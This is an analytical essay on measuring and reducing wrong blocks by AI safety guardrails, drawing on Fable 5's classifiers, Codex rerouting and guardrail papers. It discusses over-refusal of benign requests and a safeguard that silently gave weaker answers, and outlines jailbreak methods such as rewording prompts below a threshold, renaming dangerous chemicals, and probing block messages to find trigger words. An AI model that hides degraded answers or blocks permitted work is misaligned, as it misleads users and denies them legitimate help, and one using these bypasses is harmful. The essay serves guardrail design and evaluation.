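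Reviewers will have to leave some reports undecided. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* notes that many of the complaints about games arrived through Claude Code's public page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Some may have come from people who did want to copy a game, but at least one came from a developer with a track record. A reviewer who has only the complaint can't check who owns the game, so forcing a yes or no would make the statistics look more certain than they are.

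If the record is incomplete, a team may be unable to explain a block even when everyone agrees it was a mistake. For example, Mike Famulare's message "Hello" set off Fable 5's classifier, and a reviewer who had only that greeting would not know why. To find the cause, the reviewer needs everything the guardrail received, including files and stored instructions, along with the version of the rule or classifier that was running at the time.

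### Why reports undercount

The guardrail in the earlier worked example wrongly blocked 9,990 harmless prompts a day. If 2% of those blocks lead to a report, the team sees about 200 and misses the rest. The 2% is an assumption, and the real share will vary by service, but it is likely to be low. Many users will rephrase the request or switch to another product instead of reporting the block, and those who got a decent answer from a fallback model have little reason to complain. Others may not want to draw more attention to an account that has just been flagged. If an automated job sent the request, nobody may notice that it failed.

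Some users don't know that their request was blocked or rerouted. OpenAI was already rerouting Codex requests when only a test version of its command-line program could show a notice. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user shared what appears to be a company statement that notices in the other versions were still planned. The subscriber who posted on Hacker News found out only by reading logs, which most people would never do.

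At the other extreme, a flag may get the user banned, and a banned user presumably can't type /feedback in Codex to report the error. One person who said OpenAI had banned him for work on Samsung televisions complained on X instead, and Gogineni replied there. Public complaints can therefore reveal errors that never reach the official queue, although people with an audience are more likely to be heard.

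Reports also misrepresent which errors are common, because some users report errors more often than others. Suppose that programmers account for 1,000 of the 9,990 wrong blocks and report 10% of them, while everyone else reports about 1.1%. The team receives about 100 reports from each group, although programmers experienced only a tenth of the errors. A team that prioritized fixes by number of reports would spend too much time on the group most likely to report errors.

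For the same reason, a fall in reports is not good evidence that a guardrail has improved. Tetrate recommends tracking the false-positive rate over time and treats a decrease as a sign of success. This is reasonable if the team measures the rate independently of user reports. If the team only counts reports, the number could also fall because users have given up or because a redesign has made the reporting link harder to find.

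Still, a team would be wrong to dismiss complaints because they don't match its own figures. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI describes a rise in public reports in 2025 that Codex was performing worse. The company had no immediate evidence of this in its usage data or main product measures, but it assigned engineers to investigate full time. Those reports were about general quality rather than wrongly blocked requests, but the approach suits guardrails too, because a broad average can easily hide a serious problem that affects one group of users.

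### The Fable 5 safeguard that users could not see

Users can't report a guardrail's errors if it acts silently. Fable 5 at first silently downgraded requests about developing frontier language models. Examples in the system card, Anthropic's description of a model's abilities and safeguards, included building the systems that train a model and designing AI chips. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but less effectively and without the user knowing, whereas it switched to another model for biology and cybersecurity requests.

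Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune, but that figure doesn't separate competitors from students. A student with a bug in a training program could have received deliberately weakened advice and spent hours looking for the fault in her own code. If the block had been visible, she would at least have known to look for help elsewhere.

When the model's visible safeguards blocked a request, users saw a notice, so they could collect examples. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter article from the time of the launch, reports that examples from the biology and cybersecurity filters were already spreading online and that the filters seemed quite sensitive. Users had no such examples of the silent safeguard because it gave no notice. The article accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters, frustrating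 as they were, but calls the silent one the damaging part of the launch.

Within days Anthropic reversed course. It announced, in a statement Willison reproduces, that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using its interface would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson told Fortune that Anthropic had made "the wrong tradeoff", and apologised.

Secrecy was only part of Anthropic's explanation. The company also argued that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one, it said, can be aimed more narrowly, which let the company launch quickly with what it called very few false positives. This is plausible, since attackers who don't know they have hit a filter have less reason to look for a way around it. Anthropic also warned that the visible version might produce more false positives,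 which is consistent with this argument.

However, while the safeguard was hidden, users could not confirm or dispute the claim of "very few false positives", which depended entirely on Anthropic's own tests. A team that hides a guardrail gives up one of its main sources of evidence about errors, and errors from a hidden guardrail are the hardest for users to work around. I would need strong evidence from sampling before agreeing to hide one, and Anthropic itself concluded that hiding the safeguard was the wrong choice.

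### Random samples of blocked requests

The most direct way to count wrong blocks is to pick some blocked requests at random and have people judge them. In the worked example, the guardrail blocks 10,940 prompts a day. Suppose the team draws 200 of them, and reviewers find that 180 were harmless. The estimated share of wrong blocks is then 90%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The margin for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

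Applying this rate to all 10,940 blocks gives about 9,850 wrong blocks a day, with a likely range of 9,400 to 10,300. The true number in the example is 9,990. Reviewing the 200 user reports would have taken as long, but the team couldn't have used them to estimate this number because it wouldn't know what share of blocked users had complained.

If attacks are rare, the team can also use the sample to estimate the false-positive rate. Nearly all of the million prompts are then harmless, so dividing 9,850 by a million gives a rate of about 1%. If attacks made up a tenth of the traffic, this method would understate the rate by about a tenth.

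Halving the margin of error to 2 points takes 800 prompts instead of 200, which is more than 13 hours of work at a minute each. The extra time is often better spent on particular rules, since a rule that causes 1% of all blocks will appear only about twice in a sample of 200. The team can draw a separate sample for each rule, then weight the results by how many blocks each rule caused.

Repeated requests can also mislead reviewers. If one faulty script sends the same harmless prompt 3,000 times, that prompt will fill more than a quarter of the sample, even though only one customer is affected. Reviewers can see this if they count wrongly blocked users as well as wrongly blocked prompts.

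The margin of 4 points covers only random sampling error, not reviewers' mistakes or requests that nobody can classify from their text. If the reviewers find 180 harmless prompts, 12 attacks and 8 they can't decide on, between 90% and 94% of the sample was harmless, before adding the sampling margin. For dual-use subjects, the undecided group could be much larger.

### Monitor mode before enforcement

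A team can make the same measurement before a new guardrail blocks anyone. Tetrate advises starting in monitor mode and enforcing the rule later. During monitoring, reviewers judge a sample from the log. Users won't report errors at this stage because they don't notice them, so the team can find them only by reading the log.

Another advantage of monitor mode is that it logs requests before users adapt to the guardrail. Once the guardrail starts blocking, a biologist may stop asking about biology or cancel her subscription. Her requests then disappear from the blocked traffic, so the number of wrong blocks falls even though the guardrail hasn't improved.

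During the trial, attacks get through that the guardrail could have stopped, which would be 950 a day in the worked example. If an older guardrail is already in place, the team can still block most of them by leaving it on and running only the new one in monitor mode. The team then needs to review only the prompts on which the two disagree. If there is no older guardrail and the harm is severe, the team may reasonably enforce the new one at once and accept some wrong blocks, as Anthropic did with biology, but it should then sample blocked requests from the first day.

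### Requests that the guardrail let through

None of these methods reveals missed attacks. An attacker whose request succeeds has no reason to report it, and a missed attack doesn't appear among the blocked requests. A team that relied only on complaints would have evidence for loosening the guardrail and almost none for keeping it strict. To find that missing evidence, the team has to examine some of the requests the guardrail allowed.

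Random sampling works poorly here because missed attacks are rare, about 1 in 20,000 allowed prompts in the worked example. A sample of 200 would have about a 1% chance of containing any. Even if the team checked 3,000 allowed prompts and found no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. With 989,000 prompts allowed each day, that would mean almost 1,000 missed attacks, more than the 950 that the guardrail stops.

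A classifier's scores can speed up the search. If half of the missed attacks were among the 1% of allowed prompts with the highest scores, about 1 in 400 of those prompts would be an attack, and a reviewer could expect to find one in a day. The team should still check some low-scoring prompts at random, because a new kind of jailbreak may get a low score. This method doesn't work for a word list, which has no scores.

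### How much a block message should disclose

Honest users need enough information to recognise an error and report it. The Codex banner that Vaughan quotes told users that their conversations had "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and that responses might take longer, but it didn't identify the conversations. *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's forum, asks which activity triggered the warning, which policy it supposedly violated, and whether a manual review could remove the warning. A user who can't get answers to these questions can hardly write a useful report.

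The same details also help someone who is probing the filter. A numerical score is the most dangerous detail to reveal, because an attacker can reword a blocked prompt and see whether the change brought it closer to the threshold. Without the score, the attacker learns only whether each attempt passed.

Hiding the phrase that triggered a word list protects much less than it seems to. If one word in a 64-word prompt causes the block, an attacker can find it in six attempts by testing half of the remaining words each time. An honest user is unlikely to do this, so hiding the phrase may inconvenience her more than it does the attacker. A classifier that responds to the meaning of the whole prompt may have no single phrase to reveal.

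A sensible message would tell the user that a guardrail, not the main model, stopped the request, and give the general category, an incident number and a link to the report form. It should also name any fallback model that answered and say whether the flag affects later requests or the account. The score, the threshold and the exact rule can stay in the operator's records under the incident number, so the reviewer can find them without asking the user. Verified users who appeal may have a case for a fuller explanation.

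This doesn't remove the conflict, because any visible block gives an attacker some information. I think that is acceptable for most services. With a silent safeguard, attackers can still compare its answers with another model's, and honest users have no chance to correct the mistake.

### Storing prompts for review

Reviewers can't tell whether a blocked request was harmless unless its text was kept. But prompts may contain medical details, trade secrets or other people's private messages, and some business contracts forbid the provider from storing them after the model has answered. The incident record can still include the time, category and score, but these only show that the guardrail flagged something, not whether it was right to do so.

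A provider's records of customer activity matter more when a review affects access. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily limit a customer's API access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity. If a provider has kept few records of that activity, it may have to rely on what the customer can explain or supply.

A team can ask users for the prompt when they report a blocked request. Users can then remove private details and decide whether to share the rest. This works for individual complaints but not for counting errors, because people with sensitive requests are less likely to agree. For example, if a health service wrongly blocks patients who describe their symptoms, those prompts may be missing from the sample.

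Another option is to let the company that uses the model review the reports. In Tetrate's procedure, the company's administrators examine them, so the provider of the model doesn't need a copy. In Netskope's, the case goes to the vendor for analysis, which may give the customer more expert help but requires sharing the content. Many companies could reasonably use an internal queue for confidential material and send the vendor only rewritten examples, after checking that these still trigger the guardrail.

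To avoid storing prompts, a provider could also have a second language model judge each blocked request immediately and keep only the verdict. The second model may make the same mistakes as the first, so the team would need to compare its verdicts with human judgments on some requests that users had agreed to share to find out how far to trust it.

Reviewing allowed traffic is the hardest part to justify on privacy grounds. In the worked example, reviewers sampling at random would have to read about 20,000 prompts to find one missed attack, and almost all of those prompts would come from people who had done nothing wrong. Reviewing mainly high-scoring prompts reduces that number considerably, but people who write about sensitive subjects for good reasons will have their messages read more often than others.

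## Should the filter be loosened for everyone, or the block made milder?

A team with too many false positives can raise the threshold, so the guardrail flags fewer requests from everyone, or keep the threshold and treat flagged requests less harshly. Raising the threshold lets more attacks through. A milder action doesn't have to, as long as it still stops attackers from getting what they want. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

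### Two costs and a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, C_block the cost of blocking a harmless request and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through. If the guardrail blocks the request, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_block, since the block is a mistake only if the request was harmless. If it lets the request through, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_block, and solving for *p* gives the rule:

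block when *p* > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

Suppose a wrong block does 10 units of harm and a missed attack does 1,000. Blocking a request then does less expected harm than allowing it when the probability of an attack is above 10/1,010, or about 1%. At that cut-off, about 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, but blocking all 100 is still worthwhile because the 99 wrong blocks do 990 units of harm and the one attack would have done 1,000.

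A team can use the same costs to test a proposal to loosen the filter. The guardrail in the earlier example makes 9,990 wrong blocks a day and misses 50 attacks, which comes to 99,900 + 50,000 = 149,900 units. A higher threshold that halved the false-positive rate would prevent 4,995 wrong blocks, saving 49,950 units. But if it also let 50 more attacks through, so that the guardrail caught 90% of them instead of 95%, those attacks would add 50,000 units and cancel the saving.

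The team can check this before changing the filter by reviewing requests whose scores fall between the old threshold and the proposed one. If clearly fewer than 1% of them are attacks, loosening the filter is worthwhile. The sample has to be large because, at the break-even rate of 1%, 1,000 of these requests would contain about ten attacks, give or take six.

### What a milder action changes

An operator could instead send flagged requests to a weaker model that can't help an attacker. If a harmless user's somewhat worse answer counts as a loss of 2 units, compared with 10 for a block, the total daily loss falls from 149,900 to 69,980 units at the same threshold. The guardrail still misses the same 50 attacks. On these numbers, the milder action is much better than loosening the filter.

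The milder action also lowers the cut-off to 2/1,002, or about 0.2%. The operator now has reason to flag requests with only a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful, which means accepting more false positives. A user whom the guardrail flags five times as often, with a fifth of the inconvenience each time, is no better off than before. If the operator lowers the cut-off all the way to 0.2%, some of the fallback's benefit goes into extra protection, and a team that tracks only its false-positive rate will think the guardrail has got worse.

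The 0.2% threshold depends on the fallback preventing all of the harm. If a tenth of the harm remained, a fallback would be the best choice for requests with a probability of harm between about 0.2% and 7%, and a full block would be better above that. An operator might therefore want two thresholds, one for the fallback and one for the full block.

How long the action lasts also matters. If one wrong flag sends 50 of a user's requests to the weaker model, the loss is about 100 units, ten times that of a single block, and the cut-off rises to about 9%. A lasting downgrade makes sense only if the user's later requests are also likely to be harmful.

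### Where the rule stops working

The rule requires a probability of harm, and classifier scores often aren't probabilities. If a classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, its scores may be accurate for that mixture but not for real traffic. In traffic where 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a score of 0.5 from such a classifier would correspond to a probability of about 0.1%. To flag requests with at least a 1% chance of harm, the team would need a threshold near 0.91. A threshold of 0.01 would flag requests with as little as about a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm. Matching scores to observed frequencies is called calibration, and it requires labelled examples from the service's own traffic.

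The harm from a missed attack is even harder to estimate. If it were 100,000 units instead of 1,000, the cut-off would fall from 1% to 0.01%, and for biological weapons nobody can say confidently which figure is closer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper on classifiers against chemical and other weapons, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) avoided the question by capping false positives. They chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The caps were looser for single-turn conversations (5%) and for OR-Bench (5 added percentage points). A cap is easier to apply than a rule that weighs harms, although any cap implies some judgment about how much a missed attack matters.

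It may be wrong to assume that every missed attack does the same harm. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert who wants to build such a weapon needs detailed, correct answers to the great majority of his questions. In their simplified model, he has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so his chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6% if the steps are independent. One stray answer would therefore do little damage compared with a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly every question in a field.

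Attackers also adapt by rewording a blocked request until its score drops below the threshold. Requests just under the threshold then include more attacks than expected from their scores, and a team that calibrated on last month's traffic will have set its threshold too high. The team can compensate by setting it lower than the rule would, and Anthropic did something like this with Fable 5.

### The safety margin around Fable 5

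Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers have a safety margin like the one in biology, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. Its reasons were that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that users can trick them. In a separate post on the same safeguards, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

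| Category | Examples | What the Fable 5 classifiers should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or other malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
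| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

The margin covers much of the third category and part of the fourth. Anthropic calls a block in the benign category a likely false positive. The low-risk category is less clear, because the company says it would expect to allow many of these requests but blocks a large fraction of them. Two auditors with the same logs could report quite different false-positive rates, depending on how they counted blocked low-risk requests.

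Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading detection software. It prohibits them because it judges that they help attackers much more than defenders, not because it thinks the average user intends harm.

Anthropic also claims that the margin protects against small jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if the classifier's boundary is far enough from the dangerous requests, someone who gets slightly past it reaches only material that was probably harmless. Anthropic considers all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 to be of this minor kind.

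The best-known case is only a partial fit. Researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June, three days after its launch. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. This is reasonable evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. But exploit development is in the high-risk category on Anthropic's list, well beyond the margin, so the bypass was minor because it added little to existing tools, not because of the margin.

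Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Even if the bypass did little harm, the government reaction gave Anthropic a reason to accept that trade. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 from all users until 1 July. For an operator, C_miss includes government reactions as well as the harm attackers do, and the reactions may account for much more of it.

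Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which could help estimate C_miss. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If the first score is zero, the rating stops there. In one example, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as severe at that time, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would rate as zero today because every scanner detects it. By this reasoning, C_miss falls as other tools catch up, so an operator can loosen a filter even if its classifier hasn't improved.

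Anthropic loosened the cyber filter in September 2026. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, users can look for software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic still sends penetration testing, exploit generation and the scanning of compiled programs to an Opus model. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, which the announcement also describes as 60% fewer false positives. The two measures differ because the old policy was meant to block some of the requests that now pass, so part of the fall comes from the change of policy rather than from better accuracy.

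It is harder to tell how much the change reduced protection. Anthropic tested the new safeguards, commissioned two outside organisations to do the same, and found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. That is reassuring about the worst case, but it doesn't measure how many more low-level attacks get through.

### Fallback at Anthropic and OpenAI

The cost rule favours a fallback only if the weaker model is less useful to an attacker. Anthropic reports in the Fable 5 system card that the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers hand those tasks to Opus 4.8. An attacker who triggers the fallback therefore gets roughly what he could have had by choosing Opus 4.8 himself. The fallback doesn't prevent all harm, but the decision to release Fable 5 should depend on how much harm it adds to what was already possible, and the fallback adds almost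 none.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a request to Fable 5 or 5.1 is flagged in the company's own apps, cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. The classifier may fire again after the switch because the flagged request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that message before switching back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they can reword it.

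A wrong flag therefore does more harm if the user doesn't notice the switch or know how to undo it. It can also cost money. Anthropic charges for requests refused before any answer appears if they were flagged for biology, frontier model development or distillation (using a model's answers to train a copy of it). Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The charge makes probing the filter more expensive, but a user with a harmless question pays the same fee. Anthropic charges only in the categories with the fewest false positives, which suggests that it considered the effect on these users, and it doesn't charge for cyber requests refused at the same stage.

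The rerouting of Codex requests to GPT-5.2 was a similar fallback. OpenAI still described it in June 2026, but only for GPT-5.3-Codex, and named no fallback for later models. OpenAI's early checks worked largely at the account level, so unless a programmer joined the company's trusted-access programme, one wrong flag could affect all her work, including work unrelated to security, and not only the flagged request.

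Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still has classifiers that stop high-risk cyber and biology requests, while its sister model Mythos 5.2 runs without some of them.

### The case against a wide margin and a fallback

The first complaint is that users pay for the strongest model and sometimes get a weaker one. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, with Opus 4.8 completing the tasks on which Fable's cyber safeguards intervened. If the safeguards account for the whole gap, they reduce the number of tasks solved by about a twelfth. Some of the gap may be chance, since the announcement gives no margin of error for this test. The gap is also an average across programming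 tasks, so it is a poor guide to the effect on people who work mostly in a restricted field.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong post reviewing the system card, defends the fallback on the grounds that Anthropic was never going to offer Mythos to everyone, so without the fallback users would have gotten Opus all of the time instead of 5% of the time. Anthropic makes a similar argument about biology, saying that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, including for people in every other field.

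This is a convincing defence of releasing the model with a fallback. Even a biologist who got Opus for nearly every request had lost little compared with using Opus from the start. But it doesn't justify the size of the margin, because Anthropic could have released the same model with the same fallback and a narrower margin. At launch, Anthropic itself described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal". According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), its head of product management, Dianne Penn, called the approach "deliberately more conservative" and expected fallbacks on benign requests to decline as testing went on.

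The other complaint is that harmless users bear C_block, but the company chooses its value and has reasons to choose a low one. If Fable 5 helped someone carry out an attack, Anthropic would face investigations and bad publicity. If it gives a thousand programmers slightly worse answers, most of them will complain but keep using it. The company will therefore tend to set the cut-off lower than its users would, even if it is sincere about the danger. Competition pushes the cut-off up, but only where users can leave for a comparable model with looser filters.

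In cybersecurity, C_block can include attacks, because someone may exploit a flaw while the filter delays a defender who is trying to fix it. An operator who counts a wrong block only as an annoyance will leave these attacks out.

Anthropic doesn't decide entirely alone. The export controls show that the US government can impose serious consequences on Anthropic for a missed attack, and government researchers tested the safeguards before the model returned. But this outside pressure all concerned missed attacks, and no outside body represented the people whose harmless requests the filter blocked. Anthropic describes its trade-off without giving figures. If it published the block rate it would accept in each field, users could at least dispute the number.

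### Better classifiers

Kumar and colleagues, who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, propose a "no free lunch" hypothesis: any attempt to reduce the amount of harmful content that gets through must make a service less useful or harder to use, for instance by blocking more harmless content. This is nearly always true when an operator adjusts the threshold of a fixed classifier, since doing so reduces one kind of error and increases the other. But an operator can also replace the classifier, and two Anthropic papers show both kinds of error falling together.

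The prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2025 refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it and found no universal jailbreak. An improved version with the same written rules refused about 1.74% of traffic, and fewer attacks from a sample of the testers' prompts succeeded against it. The comparison somewhat favors the newer version, because the testers had aimed their attacks at the prototype. Still, changing the old classifier's threshold could not plausibly have come close to cutting refusals 25-fold with no visible loss of protection.

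A third version covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model on its own, and added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The narrower subject may explain part of the improvement over 1.74%, and the refusal rate rose more for questions about chemistry.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons, and the researchers counted any technique that worked on more than five as a high-risk vulnerability.

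| System | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation: separate checks on prompt and reply | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier: checks the reply together with the prompt | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

All three newer designs refused less traffic than the last generation, and testers found fewer vulnerabilities per attempt in each. The old system had a weakness that changing the threshold could not fix. Attackers could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and a classifier that checked only the reply would find nothing wrong. Checking the prompt and reply together exposes the trick and also gives the classifier more evidence for recognizing harmless replies.

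The last two systems apply a milder action inside the guardrail itself. A lightweight first check examines every exchange and sends those it flags to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them. A wrong flag at this stage has almost no effect on the user, so under the cost rule the first check can have a very low threshold. In the production system, it passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the flagged exchanges.

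The evidence for the production system's extra robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. If the system had been no better than the previous generation, testers would still have found one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. It also refused more traffic than the two-stage cascade, so the usual trade-off between robustness and refusals may have returned between those two systems. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

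Anthropic's post *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, but the original's 0.38%, from 2025, came from a different sample of traffic and a different model. Compared with the last-generation system in the same paper, the drop is about 32%. The post also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The researchers measured it over a month, effectively in monitor mode.

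According to Understanding AI, the system that Anthropic developed in these two papers went into use earlier in 2026 and is the basis for Fable 5's filters. Yet Fable 5 launched with nearly all of biology blocked, only months after the paper reported the 0.05% figure. The paper's classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's also had to cover cyberattacks and almost any biology question, with a wide safety margin.

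## How can a rule be rewritten without letting attacks through?

Few teams can train a better classifier, but many can edit the written rule their guardrail applies. A narrower rule blocks fewer harmless requests, but it may also let attacks through. A team therefore has to test each edit on both attacks and the harmless requests that prompted it, release it gradually, and be ready to undo it. Published results suggest that careful editing can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, at least on test prompts, but no test can prove that a new rule blocks every attack.

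### From wrong blocks to a narrower rule

The team starts with blocks that reviewers have confirmed as classifier errors. It groups them by the rule that caused them, then looks for what the requests in each group have in common, because one edit can often fix a whole group.

Park, Kim and Shim (2026) give a small example in *PolicyGuard*. Their guardrail checks what programmers type to a coding agent and blocks messages that contain passwords, personal data or confidential business information. A language model judges each message against a policy written in a plain text file. In the final test, the guardrail wrongly blocked 17 harmless messages. Seven were about procedures, such as how to rotate (regularly replace) API keys, the secret codes that give a program access to a service. Five contained clearly labelled test data that looked real, and three contained Korean words that sound like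 confidentiality markings. The model was too cautious about the other two.

Adding one sentence to the policy, to allow questions about managing keys if the message contains no actual key, might fix the largest group of false positives. It could also lead the judge to allow more sensitive messages that refer to a secret without quoting it, such as "use the prod key from vault". The guardrail already missed 13 sensitive messages, and five were of this kind. A better draft would allow questions about how to replace or store keys, block instructions to fetch or use a particular one, and give an example of each. Park and colleagues had already frozen their policy, so they tried neither wording.

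Even an edit that changes only the format needs testing. When Park and colleagues rewrote the same policy as JSON, a structured data format, the share of sensitive messages it caught fell from 96.5% to 92.7%.

The team should edit a copy of the rule. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber does this for its customer-facing agents. The live guardrail runs on a saved version of the rule, so editing the draft doesn't change what it blocks.

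### Regression sets and held-out prompts

Next, the team runs the old rule and the draft on a regression set, a fixed collection of prompts with agreed labels. The set should include the wrongly blocked prompts that led to the edit, harmless requests that already pass, and attacks that the old rule catches. Comparing results prompt by prompt is better than comparing totals. If the draft catches five new attacks but misses five that the old rule caught, the total stays the same and the new misses don't show up.

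Uber tests each draft rule on three sets of messages: one of clear-cut cases, one of attacks and difficult borderline cases, and one sampled from real traffic. The draft has to meet preset limits on all three. Real traffic is unlabeled, so a stronger model judges the sampled messages without access to the guardrail's verdicts. Reviewers then check the cases where the two disagree and some where they agree, since both can be wrong.

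Harmful and harmless prompts are most useful in pairs on the same subject. For example, Oblakov and colleagues match harmful prompts about fascism with harmless ones about its history. A draft rule that allowed anything mentioning fascism would correctly allow every harmless prompt but also let the harmful ones through.

The team has to settle the labels before testing, because a disputed label can change the result more than an edit to the rule does. Pal and colleagues tested messages that combined a permitted request with a forbidden one, and the guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. For the same set of decisions, the guardrail's false-positive rate was 17.1% when the researchers labelled these messages as permitted and 3.6% when they labelled them as forbidden.

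After several rounds of edits, a rule can fit the regression set and little else, so the team also needs held-out prompts that nobody looks at while drafting the rule. Near-copies have to go in the same set, or the held-out prompts won't really be new. Park and colleagues kept prompts from the same template together, and Uber does the same with variants from a single attack campaign.

Oblakov and colleagues set aside one collection before development and used it only once, after their model was final. It included the safe replies from jailbreak conversations described earlier, which their guard flagged far more often than the safe replies in the development set. Without this collection, they might never have noticed the problem. A team that edits its rule in response to such a test needs new held-out prompts for the next one.

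### Release, rollback and retirement

A draft that passes these tests can run in monitor mode beside the live rule. Any attack that only the draft would miss must be among the requests that the live rule blocks and the draft would allow, so these new misses are much easier to find than attacks the live rule already misses.

In the earlier example, the guardrail blocks 10,940 prompts a day. Suppose the draft rule would release 3,000 of them. If reviewers read 300 of these at random and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of the 3,000, or at most about 30 extra missed attacks a day. At the costs assumed earlier, the edit stops being worthwhile at roughly 1%.

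This check covers only the attacks that people already send. Once the draft is live, someone may find a gap in it and exploit it repeatedly. The team should have testers attack the draft first, focusing on the kinds of request it newly allows.

Uber then enforces the new rule on a limited part of its traffic before using it everywhere, and a person must approve each activation. It distributes rules as configuration files, separately from the software that runs the judge, so engineers can restore the previous version without rebuilding anything. OpenAI needed a similar rollback in July 2026, when it returned Codex's Guardian check to its earlier instructions.

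Rules also accumulate, and someone has to decide which ones to retire. *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes and edits the rules. The system deletes rules that never fire and merges similar ones. In one test, it reduced 23 rules to six while its overall score rose.

Merging rules can reduce false positives, because each separate rule is another chance to block a harmless request. Deleting a rule that never fires doesn't reduce them, and the rule may be there to stop a rare attack. Lattice made its deletions after testing on 100 conversations, and an attack that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of appearing among them. Before deleting a rule that hasn't fired, a team should test the remaining rules against the attacks that rule was written to stop.

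### Four ways to approve an edit

PolicyGuard, Lattice and Uber's procedure differ mainly in who or what approves a change. A fourth system, *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), learns from users' reports by adding written advice to the guardrail's prompt, without changing the guardrail itself. At the end of each day, a larger model turns that day's reports into general policies, such as one that allows professionals in confidential roles to share public information. Where similar cases have opposite labels, LiSA adds narrower rules to separate them.

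| Procedure | Who changes the live rule | When an edit stays | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolicyGuard, Park and colleagues | A person | Further edits bring little improvement; one final test follows | 13 of 368 sensitive prompts missed, 17 of 559 harmless ones blocked |
| Lattice, Broadhurst and colleagues | Software | The F1 score does not fall | F1 up from 82% to 93% on the conversations used for editing; 91% on unseen ones |
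| Persona Guardrail, Pal and colleagues | A person, after automated tests | It meets limits on three collections of prompts | Missed share down from 9.9% to 4.7%, false-positive rate 3.7% before and 3.6% after |
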